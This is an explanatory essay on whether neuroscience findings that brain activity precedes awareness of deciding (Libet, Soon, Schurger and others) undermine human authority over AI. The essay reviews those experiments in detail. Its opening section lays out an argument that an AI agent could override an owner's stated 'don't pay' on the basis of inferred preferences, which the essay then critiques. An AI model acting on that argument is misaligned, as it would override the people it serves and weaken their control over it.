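# Unconscious Decisions and the Authority of Human Choice over AI

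## What is the argument from unconscious decisions?

The argument from unconscious decisions is that people's choices deserve less authority than they usually get, and that a machine able to read the causes of behaviour may be a better guide to what people want than the people themselves. It is based on neuroscience experiments, the best known of them from 1983, in which brain activity came before participants' awareness of deciding to move. The usual way to keep an AI system in check is to give a person the last word, and if the argument is sound, that arrangement loses much of its justification.

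### Oversight, and two kinds of preference

Human oversight means people's power to instruct, approve, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, pays a household's bills. The owner has told it to pay whatever falls due. When a roofer's invoice for $900 arrives, the agent fills in the payment and asks her before sending the money. She can approve the payment, change the amount or refuse. Each of these responses is a form of oversight, as was her original instruction.

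In *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI*, a Taiwanese news article on who keeps the power to judge when AI does the work, 林 (2026) separates approving an action from two earlier steps, proposing an answer and accepting it as reliable. 林 gives the example of a shop that uses AI to reply to customers. If the shopkeeper asks only for fast replies, people will check only speed. If the shopkeeper also asks for clear terms, with exceptions left to staff, someone has to check whether a reply promised a refund without permission. 林 adds that Taiwan's guidelines for government offices require the official in charge to make the final judgement and forbid using unconfirmed AI output as the sole basis for a decision.

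Now suppose the owner answers, "Don't send it." That is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want in an instruction, answer or approval. But she has paid this roofer within a day four times before, and last spring she complained about a late fee, so the agent might conclude that she wants the bill paid. That is an inferred preference, meaning what a system concludes a person wants based on their behaviour, past choices or bodily signals. (Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences".) The two preferences conflict, and the agent can act on only one.

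If the AI holds the payment because she said so, it defers to her. Deference means that an AI lets a person's stated choice settle what it does, even where its own estimate differs. A deferring AI can still remind her of the late fee and ask again, but it cannot send the money. Endorsement is a broader term that means a person's approval of an action, a goal or a desire, either on the spot or after reflection. Immediate and reflective approval can differ, as when someone taps "approve" in a hurry and regrets it at the end of the month.

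Deference makes most sense if a choice has authority, meaning that others have a reason to comply because the person made it, not only because it is wise. The owner may have a good reason to hold back the $900, such as a roof that still leaks, or no reason she could name. If her choice has authority, the agent has a reason to hold the payment either way.

### The argument step by step

The argument attacks that authority. Its steps are these:

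1. Brain activity begins a decision before the person is aware of deciding.
2. So the conscious person does not make the decision.
3. A choice has authority only if the conscious person makes it.
4. A system that reads the causes of a person's behaviour can do better than the person at working out what they want.
5. So AI systems should rely less on what people choose or approve, and more on what the systems infer.

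In the case of the roofer's bill, the owner's brain had begun to produce the "no" before she knew of it, so she, the conscious person, only found out about the decision. Her "no" therefore has no special authority over the agent, which has years of her payment records and perhaps her heart rate. So the agent should give her answer less weight, and it should pay the bill if the records favor paying strongly enough.

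The evidence for premise 1 goes back to the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. In his experiments, according to Scientific American's *How a Flawed Experiment “Proved” That Free Will Doesn’t Exist*, the brain seemed to register the decision to move before the person consciously decided. The biologist Jerry Coyne combined premises 1 and 2 in *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously*, a 2013 post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He reported that researchers could use brain scans to predict a person's choice between two options several seconds before the person reported deciding. The predictions were 55 to 70 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Coyne thought this obviously implied that by the time we are conscious of a choice, our genes and environments have already made it for us.

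The step from premise 1 to premise 2 assumes that whatever begins a decision also makes it. But early brain activity might begin a choice without making it, just as a complaint begins a lawsuit without deciding it.

The conclusion needs both premise 3 and premise 4. If premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, the owner's "no" has no authority, but it may still be the best evidence anyone has of what she wants, and the agent would do well to follow it. If premise 4 is true but premise 3 is false, the agent knows what she wants better than she does, which makes it a valuable adviser, but she keeps the right to turn down its advice.

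Premises 1 and 2 depend on what the experiments measured and whether the brain had already decided before the person knew. Using these premises against human oversight also depends on whether the findings apply to decisions like the one about the roofer. Premise 3 depends on whether a choice must begin consciously to deserve respect. Premise 4 depends on how far people misjudge their own reasons, whether inferred preferences are the better guide, and what happens when a machine acts on brain signals that precede awareness. The conclusion depends on when an AI should follow what a person says over what it infers.

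### Harari's version

The best-known proponent of this argument is Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of the bestsellers *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. In a Carnegie Council talk about *Homo Deus*, which shares the book's title, Harari (2017) described two transfers of authority. In medieval Europe, authority came from God, and people seeking guidance asked a priest or read the Bible. Over the last two or three centuries, humanism moved authority to human feelings and free choices, so that voters decide who rules and customers decide which car is good. Harari thinks authority is now shifting again, to data and the algorithms that process it, and he calls the outlook behind this shift "dataism".

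Harari's example is choosing a book. A humanist wanders round a bookshop and follows a gut instinct. Amazon recommends titles based on what the customer and millions of similar people have liked. A Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, also records which pages the reader takes slowly and where the reader gives up. With face recognition, it could register laughter and boredom. The final step, which Harari expected within five to ten years of 2017, was a sensor on or in the body that tracks blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity sentence by sentence. At that point, preferences inferred from the reader's reactions would have replaced stated ones.

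Harari argued that the algorithm would only have to make better decisions than the average human, who makes terrible mistakes about what to study and whom to marry. People would hand over authority through experience, much as drivers learn to trust Google Maps after ignoring it and getting stuck in traffic.

The map example is weaker support for premise 4 than it seems. A driver who follows Google Maps has already entered the destination, so the app only has to find the route, which it does better than the driver. Choosing a spouse is different because much of the difficulty is deciding what one wants. "Better" in premise 4 can mean better at predicting what someone will do, better at knowing what they want, or better at getting it for them, and being better at one does not guarantee being better at the others.

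Harari's grounds for denying free will also differ from those in Coyne's 2013 post. In Nautilus' interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he argues from the causes of decisions, not their timing. He says that scientists know of deterministic processes, random processes and mixtures of the two, and that none of these amounts to freedom. In his view, people act on their desires but do not choose them. The legal scholar McCay (2018), in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*, points out that this is an attack on libertarian free will, the power to make choices that are neither determined nor random. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think that praise and blame can be justified without it. The half-second before a movement hardly matters to Harari's argument for premise 2, because a decision that began in full awareness would also have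 causes.

Why, then, did anyone ever trust human feelings? Harari, in *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of excerpts from the 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, gives a practical answer. Feelings were never free, but they were the best method available for deciding whom to marry or which party to vote for, because no outsider could read them. The KGB could have watched a person every minute of the day and still lacked the biology and the computing power to make sense of what it saw. Harari puts this as a formula, which he repeated to the World Economic Forum in Davos two years later:

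B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's formula, biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans, meaning to understand and manipulate them better than they understand themselves. The formula is a slogan, and nobody can put numbers into it, but multiplication fits the KGB case, because plenty of data is of little use when the other two factors are close to zero. The formula also shows how heavily Harari's version of the argument depends on premise 4. If feelings had authority because nobody could read them, they lose it once a machine can, whatever the experiments on timing turn out to mean.

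McCay points out that Harari ends *Homo Deus* by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms, and grants that if they are not, computers will be unable to understand people and direct their lives. McCay explores that possibility through the work of David Hodgson, an Australian judge and philosopher who held that people also reason in a way no fixed rule captures. For example, someone torn between a promise to help a friend and dinner with an attractive stranger has to weigh duty against desire without a common scale. McCay does not try to prove Hodgson right, and the paper's subject is the economic value of human work. But if Hodgson is right, even a complete record of a person's past would leave some of their choices open.

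### A prediction and a warning

Harari fears the shift of authority to algorithms and describes it as likely, though how likely varies with the occasion. In the 2018 book, he says authority will "probably" move to computers. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, Harari (2020) said more firmly that authority will shift as people rely on AI for more decisions, and that "this is already happening". But in the same speech he called his darker scenarios possibilities and "not a prophecy". He ended the 2017 talk similarly, remarking that North and South Korea had the same electricity and did very different things with it.

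In the Nautilus interview, he favours letting computers drive because human error causes almost all traffic accidents and the switch might prevent 90 per cent of them. Asked when giving authority to algorithms is a bad idea, he names decisions about what to study, where to live, whom to marry and how to vote.

Harari is most frightened by who would hold the readings. At Davos he asked the audience to picture a North Korean who must wear a biometric bracelet while the leader speaks on the radio. The listener claps and smiles, the bracelet registers anger, and the next day the listener is in the gulag. The state in this story infers the listener's attitude correctly despite the applause, so accuracy alone evidently does not ensure that a system serves the person it reads.

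The 2018 excerpts raise a further difficulty for premise 4, because the techniques that let a company read feelings also let it change them. Harari expects manipulation to make feelings less trustworthy, until people have to rely on algorithms as a pilot with vertigo relies on instruments. But the pilot's instruments did not cause the vertigo, whereas a company that spends years shaping a customer's tastes and then infers those tastes from the customer's behaviour is partly measuring the effects of its own influence.

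Harari's recent statements take the same position. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he warns that AI could be "a great manipulative psychopath". *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (The Nerve, 2026) carries extracts from a London conversation that October. 林 reports that in this conversation he named loss of control over more powerful AI as a grave risk and maintained that the public still has time to choose between different paths.

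### Three conclusions that people run together

Discussions of unconscious decisions often conflate three claims: that there is no free will, that people's reports about themselves are unreliable, and that their choices need not be respected. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

The claim that there is no free will is a disputed claim about how choices come about. In *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, the philosopher Zangwill calls it "not remotely true" that science has disproved free will, and notes that other philosophers have strongly contested the usual reading of Libet's results. Zangwill also objects to Harari's statement in *Sapiens* that scientists increasingly trace behaviour to hormones, genes and synapses "rather than" to free will. Perhaps free will consists of hormones, genes and synapses. Harari needs to argue against that possibility, but by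 writing "rather than" he assumes it is false.

The unreliability of self-reports concerns how well people know themselves. In Nautilus, Harari gives the example of someone who insists they are not angry while a monitor on their heart, brain and blood pressure puts their anger at 6.8 on a scale of ten. Even if the monitor is right, this is not evidence for or against free will, since a being could be right or wrong about its own mood whether it was perfectly free or fully determined. An accurate anger reading also doesn't settle what the angry person wants anyone to do about it.

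The claim that choices need not be respected is about how others should behave, so no brain recording could establish it without a moral premise, which premise 3 supplies. Coyne shows how little has to follow from denying free will. In Why Evolution Is True's *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), a reply to a newspaper essay by Harari, he agrees that libertarian free will is a myth but rejects the idea that liberalism depends on it. He argues that one can defend a society that gives its citizens the widest possible freedom because trial and error has shown such societies to be good ones. Coyne is a determinist and wants to live in such a society himself.

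Harari also stops short of the last claim. He regards free will as a myth and thinks most people know themselves poorly. In The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths*, he complains that liberalism's "naïve faith" in free will leaves it badly equipped for the century ahead. But he told the interviewer that he would "definitely go for a liberal democracy" over the authoritarian governments now emerging.

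## What did the experiments measure?

Premise 1 is that brain activity begins a decision before the person is aware of deciding. It rests on experiments with small movements, mostly of a wrist or finger. The early studies compared the time when electrical activity in the brain began to change with the time when participants said they first felt the urge to move. Later studies tried to predict which of two options a person would pick.

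### Libet's experiment

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas before self-initiated movements, which are movements whose timing the person chooses without an external signal. This build-up became known as the readiness potential, and it is seen on average in the second or so before the movement. Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious intention to move appears equally early.

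In a later exchange about the experiment, Haggard and Libet argued that an intention could start the brain's preparation if it came before the readiness potential, but must be a consequence of brain activity if it came afterwards. Strictly, though, the later timing shows only that the intention didn't start the preparation. It could still affect how the preparation ends.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six college students, one of whom had brain signals too weak to be of much use. The procedure was as follows:

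1. The student sat back in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away.
2. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but it took 2.56 seconds to go round instead of 60. Each "second" on the dial therefore lasted about 43 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).
3. The student let the spot go round once and then, at any time they felt like it, quickly bent the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions, the researchers also asked the student to let the urge come on its own, without planning.
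4. A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. This gives the W time, the moment at which a participant reports first feeling the urge or intention to move.
5. Throughout, electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and electrodes on the forearm registered the instant the muscle became active.

The readiness potential is hard to see in a single recording because it is small compared with the brain's other electrical activity. The researchers therefore lined up recordings of 40 movements at the instant the muscle became active and averaged the activity before that instant. Activity unrelated to the movement tends to cancel out in the average, leaving whatever regularly comes before a movement.

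Each readiness potential was an average over a series of 40 movements, so Libet and colleagues could compare its onset with the average W time but could not tell how far apart the two were on a given occasion. Their computer also stored a recording only if the muscle became active, so they would have missed any build-up that died away without a movement.

The averages were:

| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
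|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, series with some planning ahead (12 series) | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, series of spontaneous movements (20 series) | 535 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, spontaneous series with a short build-up (5 series) | 270 ms |
| Student is first aware of wanting to move (W time) | 204 ms |
| Student is aware of actually moving | 86 ms |

Libet usually rounded the onset of the readiness potential to 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active and W time to 200, a gap of about 350 milliseconds. In the five series with a short build-up, the gap was only 87 milliseconds, although a second way of measuring the onset put it at 334. W times also varied a good deal, with one student averaging 54 milliseconds in a series and another 422.

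To test how accurately the students could report times using the clock, the researchers gave them weak electrical pulses on the hand at random times and asked when they felt them. The reports were early by about 50 milliseconds on average, which is small compared with the 350-millisecond gap. Correcting W time for this error moves it to about 150 milliseconds before the movement and makes the gap larger. But the researchers knew when they had delivered each pulse, while nobody has an independent record of when an urge occurred, a limit that Libet and colleagues acknowledged. The students also reported "actually moving" before the muscle was active. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that the students were noticing the brain's outgoing command.

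Libet and colleagues (1983) also considered whether the build-up might be fluctuating activity that produces a decision only when it reaches a threshold. They replied that something would still have to start the drift towards the threshold. Researchers still disagree about what the build-up is. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) conclude that its early part does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

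### Libet's veto

Libet thought his results left room for free will, because consciousness came too late to start the movement but early enough to stop it. His 1999 essay *Do We Have Free Will?* calculates how much time is available. The corrected W time is 150 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. In the last 50 milliseconds, the motor cortex activates the nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for a veto.

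His evidence for the veto came partly from the students, who told him they sometimes felt an urge, suppressed it and waited for another. He had no brain recordings of these occasions because there was no muscle activity to trigger the computer. In a separate experiment, people prepared to move at an agreed time and then called it off 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential still appeared. So a person can have a readiness potential without moving, at least when the time is fixed in advance.

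One objection is that the veto might also begin unconsciously. The psychologist Max Velmans accepted this possibility and held that such a veto could still be the person's own free choice. Libet disagreed, because he thought people are responsible only for what they can consciously control. He hypothesized that a conscious veto may not need any unconscious process to determine it, and defended this by saying that no experiment had ruled it out. The hypothesis fits awkwardly with his earlier finding that awareness takes about half a second of brain activity to develop. Libet answered that unconscious activity might be necessary for becoming aware of the decision to veto without determining what the decision is.

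He also came to think the result might apply more widely. In 1983, he and his colleagues said their evidence did not exclude conscious control of actions that follow deliberation. In 1999, he suggested that the same sequence might come before every voluntary act, however long the person had thought about it. His reason was that W time was about 200 milliseconds before the movement whether or not the students had roughly planned when to move. But those plans covered only the next second or so, and he still distinguished deliberating about a choice from the final intention to "act now".

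### Single neurons

Recordings from inside the brain avoid some of the limits of averaged scalp signals. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to prepare for treatment. As in Libet's experiment, the patients moved a finger when they chose and reported when they had first felt the urge. Over roughly 1,500 milliseconds before the reported urge, more and more of the neurons changed their firing rate.

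Of 760 neurons in the medial frontal lobe, a region that includes areas for planning movement, about one in six changed their firing rate, with 55 firing faster and 73 more slowly. By combining the activity of many neurons, Fried and colleagues could predict on individual trials that a decision to move was coming, with more than 80 per cent accuracy at 700 milliseconds before the reported urge. The paper's highlights, which Bownds (2011) reprinted on a neuroscience blog, give the accuracy as 90 per cent.

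This is much stronger evidence than an average over 40 movements that brain activity regularly precedes awareness. But it comes from a small group of patients whose electrodes were placed where their treatment required. Aflalo and colleagues later recorded neurons in a different region, the parietal cortex, through an implant. Fried and colleagues also suggested that the will to move might arise when the accumulating activity crosses a threshold, so high accuracy alone does not show when the brain commits to moving.

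### Predicting which hand

Libet's students always made the same movement, so his recordings could only concern when they moved. In 1999, the psychologists Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer asked eight people to press a key with the left or right index finger. The participants used the same hand throughout some blocks of trials and chose which hand to use each time in others.

Haggard and Eimer measured the ordinary readiness potential and the lateralised readiness potential. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review of this research, explains that the lateralised potential is the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain. Each side's motor cortex controls the opposite hand, so a difference shows that the brain is preparing to move one particular hand.

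They then divided each person's trials into those with early W times, which averaged 530 milliseconds before the key press, and those with late ones, which averaged 179. If the readiness potential causes the feeling of intending to move, it should start earlier when the feeling comes earlier, but it did not. The lateralised signal did start earlier, at 906 milliseconds before the press in the early trials and 713 in the late ones.

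Haggard and Eimer concluded that the readiness potential does not cause awareness of the intention, but that preparation to move a specific hand might. Their study gives Libet mixed support, because brain activity again came before awareness, but the activity he had measured apparently did not produce it. The link between awareness and the lateralised signal is also fragile, since removing either of two participants would have made it statistically non-significant.

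Fried's patients provide some further evidence. When they chose which hand to use, neurons on the side of the brain opposite the chosen hand increased their firing more than those on the same side, according to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*.

### Seven seconds ahead

The longest lead times come from brain scans. Soon, Brass and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. The researchers tested 36 people and picked 14 who pressed left and right buttons about equally often without being told to. They scanned them and analysed the data from 12.

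In the scanner, participants watched letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose the left or right button, pressed it at once and remembered which letter was on the screen when they decided. On average, they pressed about 22 seconds into a trial. In roughly nine trials out of ten, they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

The researchers trained a computer program, called a classifier, to distinguish left choices from right ones using the pattern of activity in a small sphere of brain tissue. They trained it on nine of a participant's ten runs, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each run had been the test run. Then they did the same for other spheres across the brain and for other moments before and after the decision.

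Activity in the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, and around the precuneus, towards the back of the head, contained information about the choice seven seconds before participants reported making it. Allowing for the delay in the blood signal, Soon and colleagues put the lead at up to 10 seconds. Activity in areas concerned with movement was a better predictor of when participants would decide, about five seconds ahead.

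These longer gaps answer one objection to Libet's experiment, that participants may misreport the time of their urge by a few hundred milliseconds. An error of that size could matter a great deal when the gap is 350 milliseconds, but hardly at all when it is seven seconds.

The accuracy was low, however. Soon's 2017 dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, reports about 60 per cent for this study and two that followed. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Stefan Bode and colleagues repeated the button task with a more powerful scanner and reached 57 per cent. In *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), Soon and colleagues replaced the buttons with mental arithmetic. Participants decided whether to add or subtract numbers, and the scans predicted their choice four seconds before they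 reported making it. In *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* (2019), Koenig-Robert and Pearson asked people to choose which of two images to imagine and found predictive patterns up to 11 seconds before the choice.

In a control experiment in the 2008 study, seven people chose a hand when signalled, held the choice in mind and pressed a button later. The frontopolar cortex contained information about the choice while they were consciously making it, so activity in that region can accompany a conscious choice as well as precede one. Soon's co-author John-Dylan Haynes said in a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2008) that the researchers did not yet know where the final decision was made, or whether a person could still reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

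### What 60 per cent accuracy means

Suppose a person makes 100 choices between left and right, 50 of each. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will be right about 50 times, and a classifier with 60 per cent accuracy will be right about 60 times. Someone who bet one dollar at even odds on each of the classifier's predictions would make a profit of about $20.

Information theory gives another way to measure this. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If the classifier is right with probability *p*, and errs equally often in both directions, the information it supplies about each choice is:

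I = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.6, this comes to 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits. Over 100 choices, the classifier provides about 3 of the 100 bits needed to identify them all. At 90 per cent accuracy, it would provide about 53.

Researchers call a result "above chance" when luck alone would rarely produce it. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 60 or more out of 100 right only about 3 per cent of the time, so a score of 60 is some evidence of a real connection, though not of a strong one. With enough trials, even 51 per cent would be statistically significant.

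The low accuracy has two possible explanations. The choice may still have been largely open seven seconds beforehand, with early activity making one option slightly more likely. Or the brain may have contained much more information than the scanner could detect, since each point in the image was a cube three millimetres wide containing a great many neurons. The 60 per cent figure fits both explanations, but it limits how useful the predictions could be. If an AI agent had a signal this weak about whether its owner would approve or refuse each bill, and both were equally common, it would get about 40 bills in 100 wrong.

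### Predicting a choice without a scanner

A classifier can predict the button presses as well without brain data. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated the button task with 20 students in Glasgow and no scanner. They gave a classifier only the student's previous button press. For the 12 students who met the 2008 study's standard for balanced responses, it predicted the next press with 61.6 per cent accuracy.

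This works because people are bad at behaving randomly. Someone who tries to be unpredictable may switch buttons too often, so that a left press makes a right press more likely. Others favour one button. If a person presses the right button 20 times out of 32, guessing the right button every time will be correct 62.5 per cent of the time. The scanning studies corrected for a preference for one button by analysing equal numbers of left and right presses. Lages and Jaworska pointed out that the presses just before the selected ones could still be unbalanced, and that traces of those earlier presses in the brain might have helped the classifier.

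Their result is less secure than the headline figure suggests. When they included 19 of the 20 students, accuracy dropped to 55.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance. The remaining student's responses were too lopsided to train the classifier. In a second experiment, 12 people chose between adding and subtracting, and accuracy was 64.1 per cent for the 11 they could analyse.

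Soon and colleagues had anticipated the worry that the predictive information was left over from earlier trials. They noted that it appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial had ended and then grew, when a leftover trace should have faded. Lages and Jaworska conceded that their results were not enough to dismiss the brain findings, but replied that some trials were short and that activity left over from those could still have affected the average. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) raised the same concern about the later arithmetic study. Soon's dissertation maintains that the predictive signals do not encode the previous decision.

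Whoever is right about the scans, the Glasgow experiment shows that predicting a choice is different from finding a decision already made. A student's last press helped predict the next one, but pressing left was not a decision to press right next.

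## Had the brain already decided before the person knew?

Brain activity regularly builds up before people report an urge to move, but researchers disagree about whether this shows that a decision has taken place. On the early-decision account, the brain is committed to a movement when the build-up begins, before the person is aware of deciding. On the late-decision account, the early build-up is not yet a commitment, and the decision comes close to the movement and to W time. Libet's conclusion depends on the early-decision account. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* that his conclusion assumes a real process starts at the onset of the readiness potential each time someone moves, and that the brain has decided by then. If the onset does not mark a decision, comparing it with W time cannot show that the decision came before awareness.

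### The accumulator model

For more than 40 years, most researchers thought the readiness potential was a sign of planning and preparation. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that its early part consists largely of random fluctuations, which look like a steady build-up only because of how researchers average them.

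Their model is a leaky stochastic accumulator. This is a running total that rises with its inputs, moves up and down at random, and constantly loses some of what it has gained. Psychologists already used such models for decisions about what a person sees, where the input is evidence from the eyes. In Libet's task, there is no evidence in favour of moving now and not a second later, so the model has only a steady push and random noise. In each small step of time, activity changes by:

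Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

- *x* is the level of activity, which starts each trial at zero.
- Δ*t* is the length of a step, here a thousandth of a second, and Δ*x* is the change in activity during it.
- *I* is the steady push towards moving. Participants know they are supposed to move at some point, and rarely wait more than about 20 seconds. Its value is 0.11.
- *k* is the leak. The higher the activity, the more of it drains away. Its value is 0.5.
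- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets the size of the noise, at 0.1.

When *x* reaches a threshold of 0.298, the brain commits to moving, and the button press follows about 150 milliseconds later.

Without noise, activity would level off at *I*/*k*, or 0.22, where the push and the leak balance. That is below the threshold, so the participant would never move. Noise scatters activity around 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above 0.22, so activity is likely to reach it before long, but at an unpredictable moment.

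Suppose a researcher lines up many trials at the moment activity crosses the threshold and averages backwards, as Libet's group did with movements. Activity is at the threshold in every trial at that moment, because that is how the researcher chose it. A tenth of a second earlier, it must still have been fairly close, because it changes gradually. Three seconds earlier, it could have been almost anywhere in its usual range, so the highs and lows cancel out in the average. The average therefore climbs smoothly to the threshold, even if activity in each trial wandered up and down and rose sharply only at the end.

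The shape of the curve follows from the equation. Once activity has settled into its usual range, its average level *s* seconds before a moment when it stands at the threshold β is:

average x = I/k + (β − I/k)e^(−ks)

With the values above, the average rises from 0.231 four seconds before the crossing to 0.249 at two seconds, 0.267 at one second and 0.298 at the crossing. No event at four seconds or at one second starts this rise. Counting only the first crossing in each trial makes the last part of it steeper.

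Schurger and colleagues chose the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same values, the model also reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 participants, accounting for 96 per cent of its variation between 3 seconds and 150 milliseconds before the press. They left out the last 150 milliseconds because brain activity then is probably part of carrying out the movement.

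They also predicted that if activity fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the person is not about to move, and a sudden signal should then produce an unusually quick response. To test this, they had thirteen people repeat Libet's task with an added instruction to press at once if they heard a click, which could come at any time. The researchers compared each person's fastest third of responses to the click with the slowest third. In the fast trials, activity had begun building up well before the click, at the same electrodes that had shown the readiness potential. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it. Some might have been about to press anyway, so they said "coincidence" when this happened, and the researchers dropped those trials, about 4 per cent of the total.

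Libet and colleagues had objected that something would still have to start the drift towards a threshold. In the accumulator model, nothing starts it, because activity is always drifting, and a very similar rise could fade away on another occasion without a movement. By accepting the task, the participant brings activity near enough to the threshold to cross it soon. Schurger and colleagues claimed only that the readiness potential could come from spontaneous fluctuations, and said that proving it does would take further research.

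### Can the build-up predict a movement?

If the build-up were a commitment to move, a computer that detected it should be able to predict the movement well in advance. Testing this requires recordings of people who wait in the same way and then do not move, and Libet's computer had stored none.

In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) made such recordings with 15 people who watched a slideshow of nature photographs. The word "manual" or "automatic" appeared before each picture. On manual trials, participants looked at the picture for at least about three seconds, then pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. On automatic trials, the computer changed the picture after a delay drawn from the same person's waiting times on manual trials. Both kinds of trial ended with a new picture after a similar wait, but only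 the manual ones ended with a movement. Each person completed between 350 and 1,400 trials.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell manual from automatic trials using half a second of brain activity, and moved this window step by step towards the change of picture. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random manual trial as more likely to be manual than a random automatic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Just after the movement, the average score reached 0.87. The usual slow build-up was there too, but it started much earlier than the classifier's success, whichever of three standard methods the researchers used to find the onsets:

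| Method of finding the onset | Build-up begins before the press | Score rises before the press |
|---|---|---|
| Last time the curve leaves its baseline | 1,130 ms | 440 ms |
| Point that takes in 90 per cent of the area under the curve | 770 ms | 340 ms |
| Statistical test | 530 ms | 100 ms |

The study's headline figure of 100 milliseconds comes from the statistical test. A few participants with early rises account for part of the 440-millisecond figure. In single trials, the classifier typically became correct and stayed correct only 85 milliseconds before the press.

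Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compare the build-up of brain activity to the weight people gain before going on a diet. Averaged over many dieters, weight rises before the diet starts, and the gain may well influence the decision. But the dieters did not decide on the day they began to gain weight, and many people gain weight without ever dieting.

Earlier studies had reported prediction much further ahead of movement because they trained classifiers to distinguish activity shortly before a movement from activity a few seconds earlier in the same trial. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues applied this method to their own recordings, the apparent prediction began one to two seconds sooner. They then tried it on two sets of simulated data, one from the accumulator model and one of "pink" noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. Neither set contained an early sign of a decision, yet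 the classifiers' scores still rose well before the supposed movement. With a matched comparison, the scores stayed at chance.

The older method goes wrong because brain signals change gradually. Signals recorded a tenth of a second apart are much alike, while those recorded three seconds apart have had time to diverge. A classifier can therefore learn to tell late signals from early ones without detecting whether a movement is coming.

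This weakens the single-neuron result of Fried and colleagues, who used an early window for comparison when they predicted decisions 700 milliseconds before the reported urge. It also affects Soon and colleagues' predictions of when people would decide, but not their predictions of left or right, because that classifier compared left presses with right presses at the same point in the trial.

eLife, which publishes reviews alongside its papers, printed two of this one. The first reviewer's main objection was that the conclusion depends on a null result, a failure to find an earlier difference, in only 15 people. The average score was in fact slightly above chance earlier on, though not by a statistically significant amount. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues argue that their classifier picked up early activity easily when they used the older comparison, and that any other difference between manual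 and automatic trials should have made its task easier. But a method that detects large signals can still miss small ones, as the reviewer pointed out in answer to this argument. The researchers themselves accept that an early commitment might exist in individual neurons and not show up on the scalp.

The same reviewer noticed that the score for 100 milliseconds before the press used activity from 600 to 100 milliseconds before it, so some of the useful information could have come well before the 100-millisecond mark. But windows that ended earlier scored much worse, so most of the information probably came from near the end of the window.

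The second reviewer objected that manual and automatic trials differ in whether a movement occurs, so the study is about movement, not intention. Someone on a manual trial could have had the intention for several seconds before pressing. This objection limits the result to showing when the brain commits to moving now, and leaves open when the person formed the intention.

### How late can a person stop?

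If the brain has already committed to a movement, the person should find it difficult to cancel. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2016) measured how late people could cancel a movement they had started to prepare. According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants waited about two seconds after a green light came on, then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before the light turned red. At first, the light turned red at random times. The researchers then used a brain-computer interface, a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or estimates of a mental state. They trained it to detect readiness potentials as they occurred and turn the light red.

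Participants could still cancel the movement if the red light came more than 200 milliseconds before it was due to begin. If the light came later, they moved anyway. A person can therefore still stop a movement after its readiness potential has begun.

Someone who believes the brain decides early can reply that people often reverse decisions. A person who decides to leave a party and is then persuaded to stay did still decide to leave. This reply is fair, but it weakens the claim, because if an early "decision" leaves the outcome open until the last fifth of a second, the person may become aware of it while there is still time to change it.

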